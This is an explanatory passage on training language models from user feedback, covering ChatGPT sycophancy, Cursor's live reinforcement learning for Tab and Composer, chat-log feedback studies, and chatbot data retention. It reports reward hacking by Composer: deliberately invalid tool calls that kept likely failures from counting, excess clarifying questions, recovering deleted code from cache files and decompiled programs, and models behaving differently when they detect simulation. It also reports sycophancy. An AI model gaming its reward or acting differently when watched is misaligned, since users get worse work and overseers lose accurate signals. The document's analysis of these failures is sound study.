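OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let some volunteers try new versions early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Long-term satisfaction is a better goal, but it is hard to measure. The obvious measure is whether people come back, and HH did well on that. OpenAI still looks at how often people return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful, its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times. But people may also come back to a chatbot because it agrees with them, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they would.

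In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and report that experts agree it is safer, but some users complained that it was cold. By October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

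The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these. Lawsuits over such cases have mostly targeted GPT-4o as a whole. In November 2025, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven suits alleging that OpenAI had released the model too early despite internal warnings about sycophancy. In another case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold sycophantic conversations to keep people engaged.

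Eight state attorneys general made the same argument when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. The allegation goes further than anything OpenAI has admitted. Training on ratings that turn out to reward flattery is different from intending to flatter users, but it is harder to call that training a mistake if a company continues it after learning its effect.

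Internal records could help show what OpenAI knew when it released HH. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The testers' Slack discussion and the A/B results would be relevant to both subjects.

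## Cursor: retraining a coding model on its users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and its maker has trained two of its models on what programmers do while they use it. Tab suggests the next edit as someone types. Composer is an agent that can take a request such as "fix the login bug", read the relevant files, run commands and change the code. Meta and OpenAI trained on hearts and thumbs that users had given earlier versions of their chatbots, then released the result as a new version. Cursor cut that cycle to a few hours, about as close to learning in real time as any deployed language model has come.

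### Deciding when to suggest

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. If Tab shows a suggestion, the user either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing, so Cursor learns within moments whether the suggestion was welcome, without asking for a rating.

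An autocomplete also has to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Sometimes the code on the screen doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, so even a perfect model would be guessing, and wrong guesses are distracting. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, added a filter for this in 2022. A simple statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted to train Tab itself to stop making bad suggestions.

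Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. One with a 20% chance earns −0.05, so showing nothing is better. A model trained to maximise this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, without needing a separate model to estimate that chance.

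The threshold is a product decision. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, it would be 10%, and Tab would interrupt people much more often. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code to suggest more edits there.

### The policy gradient

Cursor needs a way to turn these rewards into changes to the model's parameters. It can't calculate directly how a small change to each parameter would affect users' decisions. Policy-gradient methods, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, get around this with the following result:

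∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. The state s is the code in front of the user, the action a is either showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing, and R is the reward. The policy π gives the probability of each action. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur.

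For each action the model tried, the training procedure calculates how to change the parameters to make that action more likely. It moves them in that direction if the reward was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative, with bigger moves for bigger rewards. The logarithm keeps actions from getting extra weight just because the model tries them more often.

A toy model with one adjustable number shows that this works. Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability q, and users accept 40% of the suggestions they see. The average reward is 0.15 × q, so the true gradient is 0.15. The developer doesn't know this and sees only that in 100 requests, with q at 0.5, the model showed 50 suggestions and users accepted 20. The slope of log q is 1/q, or 2. Each acceptance therefore contributes 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, each of the 30 rejections contributes −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and the other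 50 requests contribute nothing. The total is 15, or 0.15 per request, which matches the true gradient.

The calculation requires on-policy data. Suppose the developer raises q to 0.8 and then reuses the same 100 requests. The slope is now 1.25, and the estimate is about 0.09 instead of 0.15. The estimate still has the right sign in this toy case, but in a real model with a huge number of parameters, similar errors can push some parameters the wrong way. Developers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the correction gets noisier as the new version diverges from the old one.

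Cursor solved this by collecting new data after every update. It released each new version to users, watched what they accepted, and used that data to update the model again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The method also needs some randomness because Tab, like X's feed, learns only from what it shows. Some users therefore have to see suggestions the model would otherwise have held back.

### Fewer interruptions

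The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was that users rejected fewer. If they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100 and rejected 70, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49.

GitHub got similar results without using live reactions as a reward. In 2025 it trained a Copilot model to predict a programmer's next edit. It first used pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code, because finished changes don't show the edits that led to them. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and trained the model to imitate them. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions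 against written criteria.

GitHub used users' reactions at the end, in A/B tests to decide which version to release. The last column below multiplies the other two changes to estimate the change in accepted suggestions.

| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
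| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

These results show that a developer can make an autocomplete more selective without retraining it on users every two hours. GitHub's method was slower, though, and the company tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer without finding one good enough to replace the May model. The results don't show which method is better, because the products started from different models and GitHub changed several things at once.

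GitHub also found that some programmers wanted fewer suggestions, while others wanted them constantly. A single acceptance threshold can't suit both groups, and GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to each person.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for its agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that most training of coding models takes place in simulated programming environments. The user's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the user, who may give vague instructions, change their mind or get annoyed, is hard to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

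Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The process takes about five hours, so the training data come entirely or almost entirely from the version that Cursor is updating.

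Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. If these changes are relative, an agent whose edits stayed 80% of the time would rise to about 82%. That improvement is small, but useful if the retraining cycle can keep producing more.

Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how many cycles the gains took. The first two measures are also probably similar to the reward, which comes from users' responses and partly from the agent's edits. If so, they have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. The latency figure is easier to interpret, although an agent can also get faster by doing less.

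### Why most of the training is still simulated

Live training only refines a model that is already good. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further, first on a large collection of code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described a paradox of live training in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. People won't use a bad model, but live training can't improve a model without feedback from its users. Live training is also inefficient, because expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for users to respond.

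Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, added that a simulation can repeat the same task many times. Suppose an agent tries a task 16 times, succeeds 14 times, and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.875, so training can treat each failure as a serious and avoidable mistake. If only one attempt succeeds, training can reinforce whatever that attempt did differently. A real user's request gives Cursor just one attempt, and a bad outcome may mean the agent did poorly or the task was hard. Cursor needs a lot of data to average out that noise.

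Mistakes also cost more. A failed simulation wastes some computing time, whereas a failed live attempt wastes a programmer's time or damages their code.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found at least two ways to hack the live reward. An agent acts through tool calls, which are formatted instructions such as opening a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted against it.

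Training can make broken calls more likely even though nobody rewards them. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the agent succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, actions that aren't penalized, such as broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

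In the other hack, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's rewarding of hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions.

Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was vague, since that is often the right response. But the reward for asking another question was never lower than the reward for attempting the edit, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

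Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty, but deliberately, by giving zero when it shows nothing. This is sensible because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion and can keep typing. Someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug, however, is worse off if it asks an unnecessary question instead.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including every step that turns users' behaviour into a score, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their problem solved and will object if it isn't. Each attempted hack is therefore in effect a bug report.

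This argument is convincing for some hacks. If a simulated reward favours simple functions, a model may learn to split code into absurdly small ones. An automatic measure of complexity would give that code a good score, but a programmer who had to work with it would probably complain or undo the change.

Cursor's own examples are weaker support. It caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it doesn't credit users with exposing the broken tool calls. Both hacks worked in the live system, with real users, because the reward didn't properly reflect the users' inconvenience. Jackson and colleagues write that increasing the reward must produce a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, but the reward didn't capture what users wanted in these two cases.

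Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model decoded a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct software it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor found both cases with AI monitoring tools. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor's researchers had also noticed the model writing long reasoning into code comments, and they added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

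A better argument for live training is that the model trains in the same environment where it is used. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and try tricks there that it doesn't use in production. Training in the product itself leaves no simulation to detect, although the model can still exploit the product's reward.

### Harms that arrive after the reward

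Users can expose a problem only if they notice it soon, because Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

Suppose a programmer asks for a page where customers can look up their orders. The agent writes code that inserts whatever the customer types straight into a database command. The page works every time the programmer tries it, so they keep the edit. Six months later, an attacker types a command into the search box and downloads the whole customer database. The edit would have counted as a success long before then, and a five-hour cycle could have produced more than 800 new versions of the agent in the meantime.

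A safer version of the page would have looked the same to the programmer and earned the same reward. If it took slightly longer to write, or needed one more round of questions, it might have earned less. Training could then favour insecure code even if no user preferred it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users who rewarded a chatbot for hiding failed bookings also couldn't see the problem. This argument about incentives doesn't establish that Composer's code became less secure.

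Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better measure of its quality than whether the user accepted it, since people have had some time to find mistakes. But people also keep code because it is good enough, replacing it would be tedious, or nobody has read it. The last reason matters more as programmers hand larger tasks to agents and check less of the work line by line.

Feedback that takes longer to arrive could help. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes tools Cursor released in September 2026 that look for security flaws and monitor a change after release to see whether it breaks anything. A developer could penalise edits that later turned out to be insecure, but the penalty would arrive too late for a five-hour training cycle, and the data would come from a much older version of the model.

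Longer tasks create a related problem, because Cursor gets fewer judgements when an agent works for hours before anyone looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues expect these judgements to be clearer, since users will assess a complete piece of work. Cassano expects longer tasks to make the training cycle longer again.

A single score for a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. If an agent makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. It recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for that step, then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor wrote these hints itself, but the method resembles learning from a user's written correction.

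### Whose code trains the model

Cursor doesn't train on a user's data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. If the setting is off, Cursor may store and train on the user's code, prompts and editing actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. For accounts created on or after October 15, 2025, it may also send prompts and limited usage data to outside model providers when the user selects their models. Users choose the setting when they sign up, and Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident.

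The data have since gone into a much broader model. Grok 4.5 became available in Cursor on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* ("Introducing Grok 4.5") says the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" from developers' real work with agents. SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until August, as Cursor (2026) announced on the 14th.

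This appears to conflict with an earlier promise. Cursor's listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, said that data from users with Privacy Mode off might improve Cursor's features but was "never for third-party training". Cursor could reply that a model it helped train is its own product, not a third party's. But a programmer who read the listing before the deal might still be surprised to learn that their sessions were used to train Grok.

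The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's own engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. That month Cursor also launched Origin, a service that stores customers' code. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was on by default for paid plans and that Cursor had published no data terms for it.

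It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued after these changes. By November, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but no longer Composer. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product itself became Grok Build at the end of the month.

Privacy Mode also affects what a model can learn from live use. Banks, hospitals and other organisations with confidential code have the strongest reasons to turn it on, so they probably contribute less to the reward than hobbyists and small startups do. Those organisations may care more about security and careful review, and less about getting a page working quickly.

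## Chat logs: how much users' replies can teach a model

Cursor can tell whether programmers liked an edit by checking whether they kept it. Developers of ordinary chatbots have no equivalent check, and hardly any users click a heart or thumb icon. Many users do write back, though, and a reply like "make it less formal" gives a developer much more information than a thumbs-down. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on such replies. A reply clearly helps a model fix the answer that prompted it. It is less clear whether it helps the model answer other users' questions, and the published results at first seem contradictory.

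### The two public logs

Companies rarely share their chat logs, so most of this research relies on two public collections from volunteers. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations collected, and gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. A larger version runs to July 2025, but the later data contain huge spikes in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like people chatting.

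Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published another million conversations, held from April to August 2023. Their website let people try 25 models for free without registering, one at a time or two side by side, and visitors gave consent by accepting the terms of use. About half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, so the conversations are further from everyday use than those in WildChat. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that these visitors' sessions tend to open with adversarial and explicit prompts.

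Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues found that retries with feedback make up about a quarter of all user messages in WildChat but 83% of those after the fifth turn, presumably because satisfied users have left by then. These retries average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request.

### One reply, three ways to learn from it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a two-sentence note thanking their landlord for fixing the boiler. The chatbot writes a long paragraph in English, and the person replies "shorter, and in French". The first complaint is fair because the person had asked for two sentences, but nothing in the request indicated that the note should be in French.

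The simplest method is to have a language model classify the reply. It would label this one as dissatisfied, and the developer could then train the chatbot to be less likely to write the long note, for example with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Williams and colleagues used with simulated ratings. But this reduces the reply to a thumbs-down, which doesn't indicate that the note was too long or what the chatbot should write instead.

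The labels are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in about 100 conversations by hand and compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Jin and colleagues use the content of the user's reply. They give the model the request, the original answer and the reply, and the model writes a new answer, in this case two sentences in French. The developer then has a preference pair, with the new answer preferred to the original, without needing an annotator to compare them.

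The researchers train on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model to score the answers during training. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the chatbot's own probabilities:

P(rewrite over original) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln r₁ − ln r₂)))

Here r₁ is the probability of the rewrite under the model being trained, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and r₂ is the same ratio for the original answer. Both ratios start at 1, so the formula gives 50%. If training makes the French note twice as likely and the English one half as likely, and β is 0.5, the formula gives 67%. Training pushes this figure towards 100%.

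A chatbot trained on many such pairs might start answering English requests in French. To limit this, Jin and colleagues add a short summary of each user's past conversations to the training prompt, so the model can associate French with users who often ask for it. The researchers also discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a rewrite at all. They add the user's reply to the original request and calculate how likely the model would then have been to write each token of its actual answer. Each token gets a score:

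score = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

With invented probabilities, three tokens from the landlord's note might score as follows:

| Token in the original answer | Without the reply | With the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear", which starts the note in English | 60% | 1% | −4.1 |
| The landlord's name | 70% | 77% | +0.1 |
| "Furthermore", which starts a third sentence | 20% | 2% | −2.3 |

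These scores replace the reward in a policy gradient like Cursor's, so training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. The method resembles Cursor's use of hints for Composer 2.5, with the user's reply as the hint. It is called self-distillation because the model learns to copy a version of itself that is given the reply.

Irrelevant replies mostly need no special handling. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?" The scores are close to zero because nothing in the arithmetic question calls for a change to the email.

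In the landlord example, however, the largest penalty is for starting the note in English, which was a reasonable choice given the request. The basic method doesn't limit that lesson to people who want French.

### How much the benchmarks improved

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on WildChat. They tested it on UserEval, which uses later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. They also used AlpacaEval, a standard test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. Both scores are the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

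| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the first answer or the reply | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 52.0 | 35.2 |

The middle row shows that most of the improvement didn't depend on what users said. Guidance from the replies accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on UserEval and half a point of the 14.3 gained on AlpacaEval. It probably helped more on UserEval because that benchmark measures how well an answer suits a particular person.

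Much of the rest probably came from filtering, which used reward models to help select good prompts and rewrites. Without the filter, training on rewrites guided by replies improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points. In a small human test, people preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the replies from that of the filter either.

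The same method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, simulated users gave replies such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The researchers knew which step was wrong because human annotators had already marked it. Real users who ask for help with a maths problem often can't find the mistake.

Self-distillation gave smaller gains, from a higher starting point. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered the maths and coding score to 13.4.

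A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5.

### When replies made training worse

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers.

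The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive and negative labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
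| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows show that seeing the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench but hurt both on WildBench. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it again hurt both models on WildBench, but on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and made almost no difference to Mistral.

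Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench's requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. With the landlord's note, for example, a model could learn to guess because it would be trained to give the new answer, in French, to a request that never mentioned French.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the feedback. Every set of new answers from GPT-4o-mini improved Mistral a great deal, even answers to random requests. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a Llama 2 model on parts of their own log. The model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench after training on open-model answers that users had voted for, and 6.03 after training on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The second set was larger, so the comparison is not quite fair.

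Praise also means different things in different logs. Liu and colleagues scored users' prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored highest on average, perhaps because people thank a chatbot for handling a difficult request well. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise scored lowest, and many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Prompts that led to complaints in that log also scored slightly below average. When a request is vague, the complaint may reflect the quality of the request more than the quality of the answer.

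### Do the judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful but the usual tests fail to detect its usefulness. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

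A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision guided by the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% if Qwen had. Language models also judged the responses in UserEval, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench, so all four could be underestimating what users' replies contribute.

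Part of this has a less interesting explanation, which is that a judge who never saw the words "in French" has good reason to mark down a French note. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone making the same request. But a language model did the sorting, and a human checker agreed with it 86% of the time. A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's.

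Their experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because whether a revision fixes such an error isn't a matter of taste. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users is missing its condition, so it deletes every user. When only one of Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions fixed the planted error, the judge failed to prefer that revision 45% of the time.

The claim in the paper's title that language models "can not detect" this signal is still too strong. When an intact answer and its corrupted version differed only in the error, the judge chose the intact one at least 96% of the time, so it can evidently detect most of these errors in a direct comparison. The failures come from the roughly 10% of cases that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only with feedback, so those errors may be harder to spot. The two revisions also differ in many other ways, and the judge seems to overrate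 changes in style.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a reply helps a model revise an answer, not whether training on replies improves later answers. They expect the finding to carry over to training, but it may not.

### Choosing which parts of a reply to learn from

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each reply into parts and sort them into three categories before training. In the landlord example, "shorter" is a Fix, because every valid answer to the original request needed to have two sentences. "In French" is a Spec, an optional refinement that suits some situations. Null covers anything that can't reliably teach the model about the original task, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

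The researchers then train two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from Fixes through self-distillation, so those lessons become part of its normal behaviour. The second learns from Specs to read the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leave the answer alone or suggest a change. For example, it might suggest French if the request mentions that the landlord lives in Lyon.

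Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of real user replies from WildChat and labeled 19% as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. By this count, about four-fifths of what users say in reply shouldn't change how a chatbot answers everyone else.

Training on 15,000 real examples raised the score of Ministral3-14B, a model from Mistral, by 3.8 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, and by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. The gain on new requests from real users was only about one point. Sending Fixes and Specs through the first add-on together lost more than half of the IFEval gain. Leaving out examples in which the second add-on should do nothing cut the IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6, well below the model's original score. Without those examples, the add-on apparently never learned to leave answers unchanged and spoiled some that were already right.

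Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from simulated users. A language model judged whether the first reply in each task was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. Simulated replies met all four conditions in 97% of tasks and real ones in 50%. Experiments with simulated users, including the one on reasoning by Jin and colleagues, may therefore make learning from replies look easier than it is.

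These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a reply helps repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues show that the repaired answer can be a bad example for other people's requests. For instance, the reply "in French" helps a model fix its answer for that user, but the French version is a bad example for requests that don't call for French. Li and colleagues' sorting suggests that such replies are common.

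Disagreement remains over how much of the loss on WildBench is due to the judge. A biased judge could hide a modest benefit, but the bias would have to be severe to explain Mistral's 20-point drop. Human judges could in principle settle this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggle to compare such long and specialised answers.

### Hostile feedback

Some users want a worse answer, such as those who praise a chatbot for breaking its safety rules. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many conversations where this could happen. Zheng and colleagues counted 13,463 in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something Vicuna-13B had written.

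Self-distillation can learn the wrong lesson from such users. If someone replies "good, now drop the warnings", the words of the warning get negative scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback. In a simulation, after only 50 exchanges with one user, Qwen3-4B's answers suited that user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. Learning this quickly is useful if each person has their own copy of the model, but in a shared model it would let a hostile group change the answers everyone gets.

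The standard warning about learning from users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. Tay is weaker evidence about training than its reputation suggests, because some of its worst posts were messages that users had told it to repeat.

Meta's BlenderBot 3x, from 2023, is a closer precedent. Meta had put an earlier version of the chatbot online and collected conversations and feedback from people who agreed to share them, some of whom tried to provoke it. The researchers looked for ways to learn from the helpful users while ignoring the trolls, and reported that the new version was better liked and safer. More recent experiments have shown that feedback from just a few users can skew a model's answers for everyone.

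One defence is to limit how much any single person can influence training, but this requires knowing which messages come from the same person. The public logs are poorly suited to testing this defence, because Zheng and colleagues let people chat without registering, and WildChat identifies users mainly by a scrambled version of their IP address. Several people may share an IP address, and a person's address may change.

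## Chatbot conversations: consent, retention and leaks

The volunteers whose conversations make up WildChat agreed to let researchers collect them. Most chatbot users have only accepted terms of service, which usually let the company train on what they type unless they change a setting. Their conversations are often more private than the public posts at issue in Europe's dispute with Meta, because people share medical results, unfinished work and arguments with their partners.

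### What happens to a chat

The companies set out their terms in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a Microsoft FAQ on Copilot. The FAQ covers versions of Copilot from before the app's update on August 18, 2026. The details for Meta AI come from Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues.

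| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | How to stop it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days |
| Claude | If the user's setting allows it | Turn off the model improvement setting | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days; training copies up to five years |
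| Gemini | By default | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default; up to three years if a reviewer has read them |
| Copilot (before the update) | By default in most countries | Turn off "Training on conversation activity" | 18 months by default |
| Meta AI (2024–2025) | By default | No opt-out outside Europe and Brazil | As long as Meta says it needs them |
| Grok (2025) | By default | Turn off a setting, or use a private chat | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days |

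ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their chat history, but Gemini users who turn off the Keep activity setting lose the history of new chats and the connection to Google Workspace. Anyone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to allow training.

Rating a chatbot's answer can override a user's opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When Keep activity is off, Google normally deletes Gemini chats after 72 hours, but if the user sends feedback, it collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files. It can keep reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to three years. Someone who presses thumbs-down on a wrong answer about their health may not realise that they are also sharing the rest of the conversation.

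Other exceptions depend on the type of chat. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting. OpenAI has a similar exception for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work.

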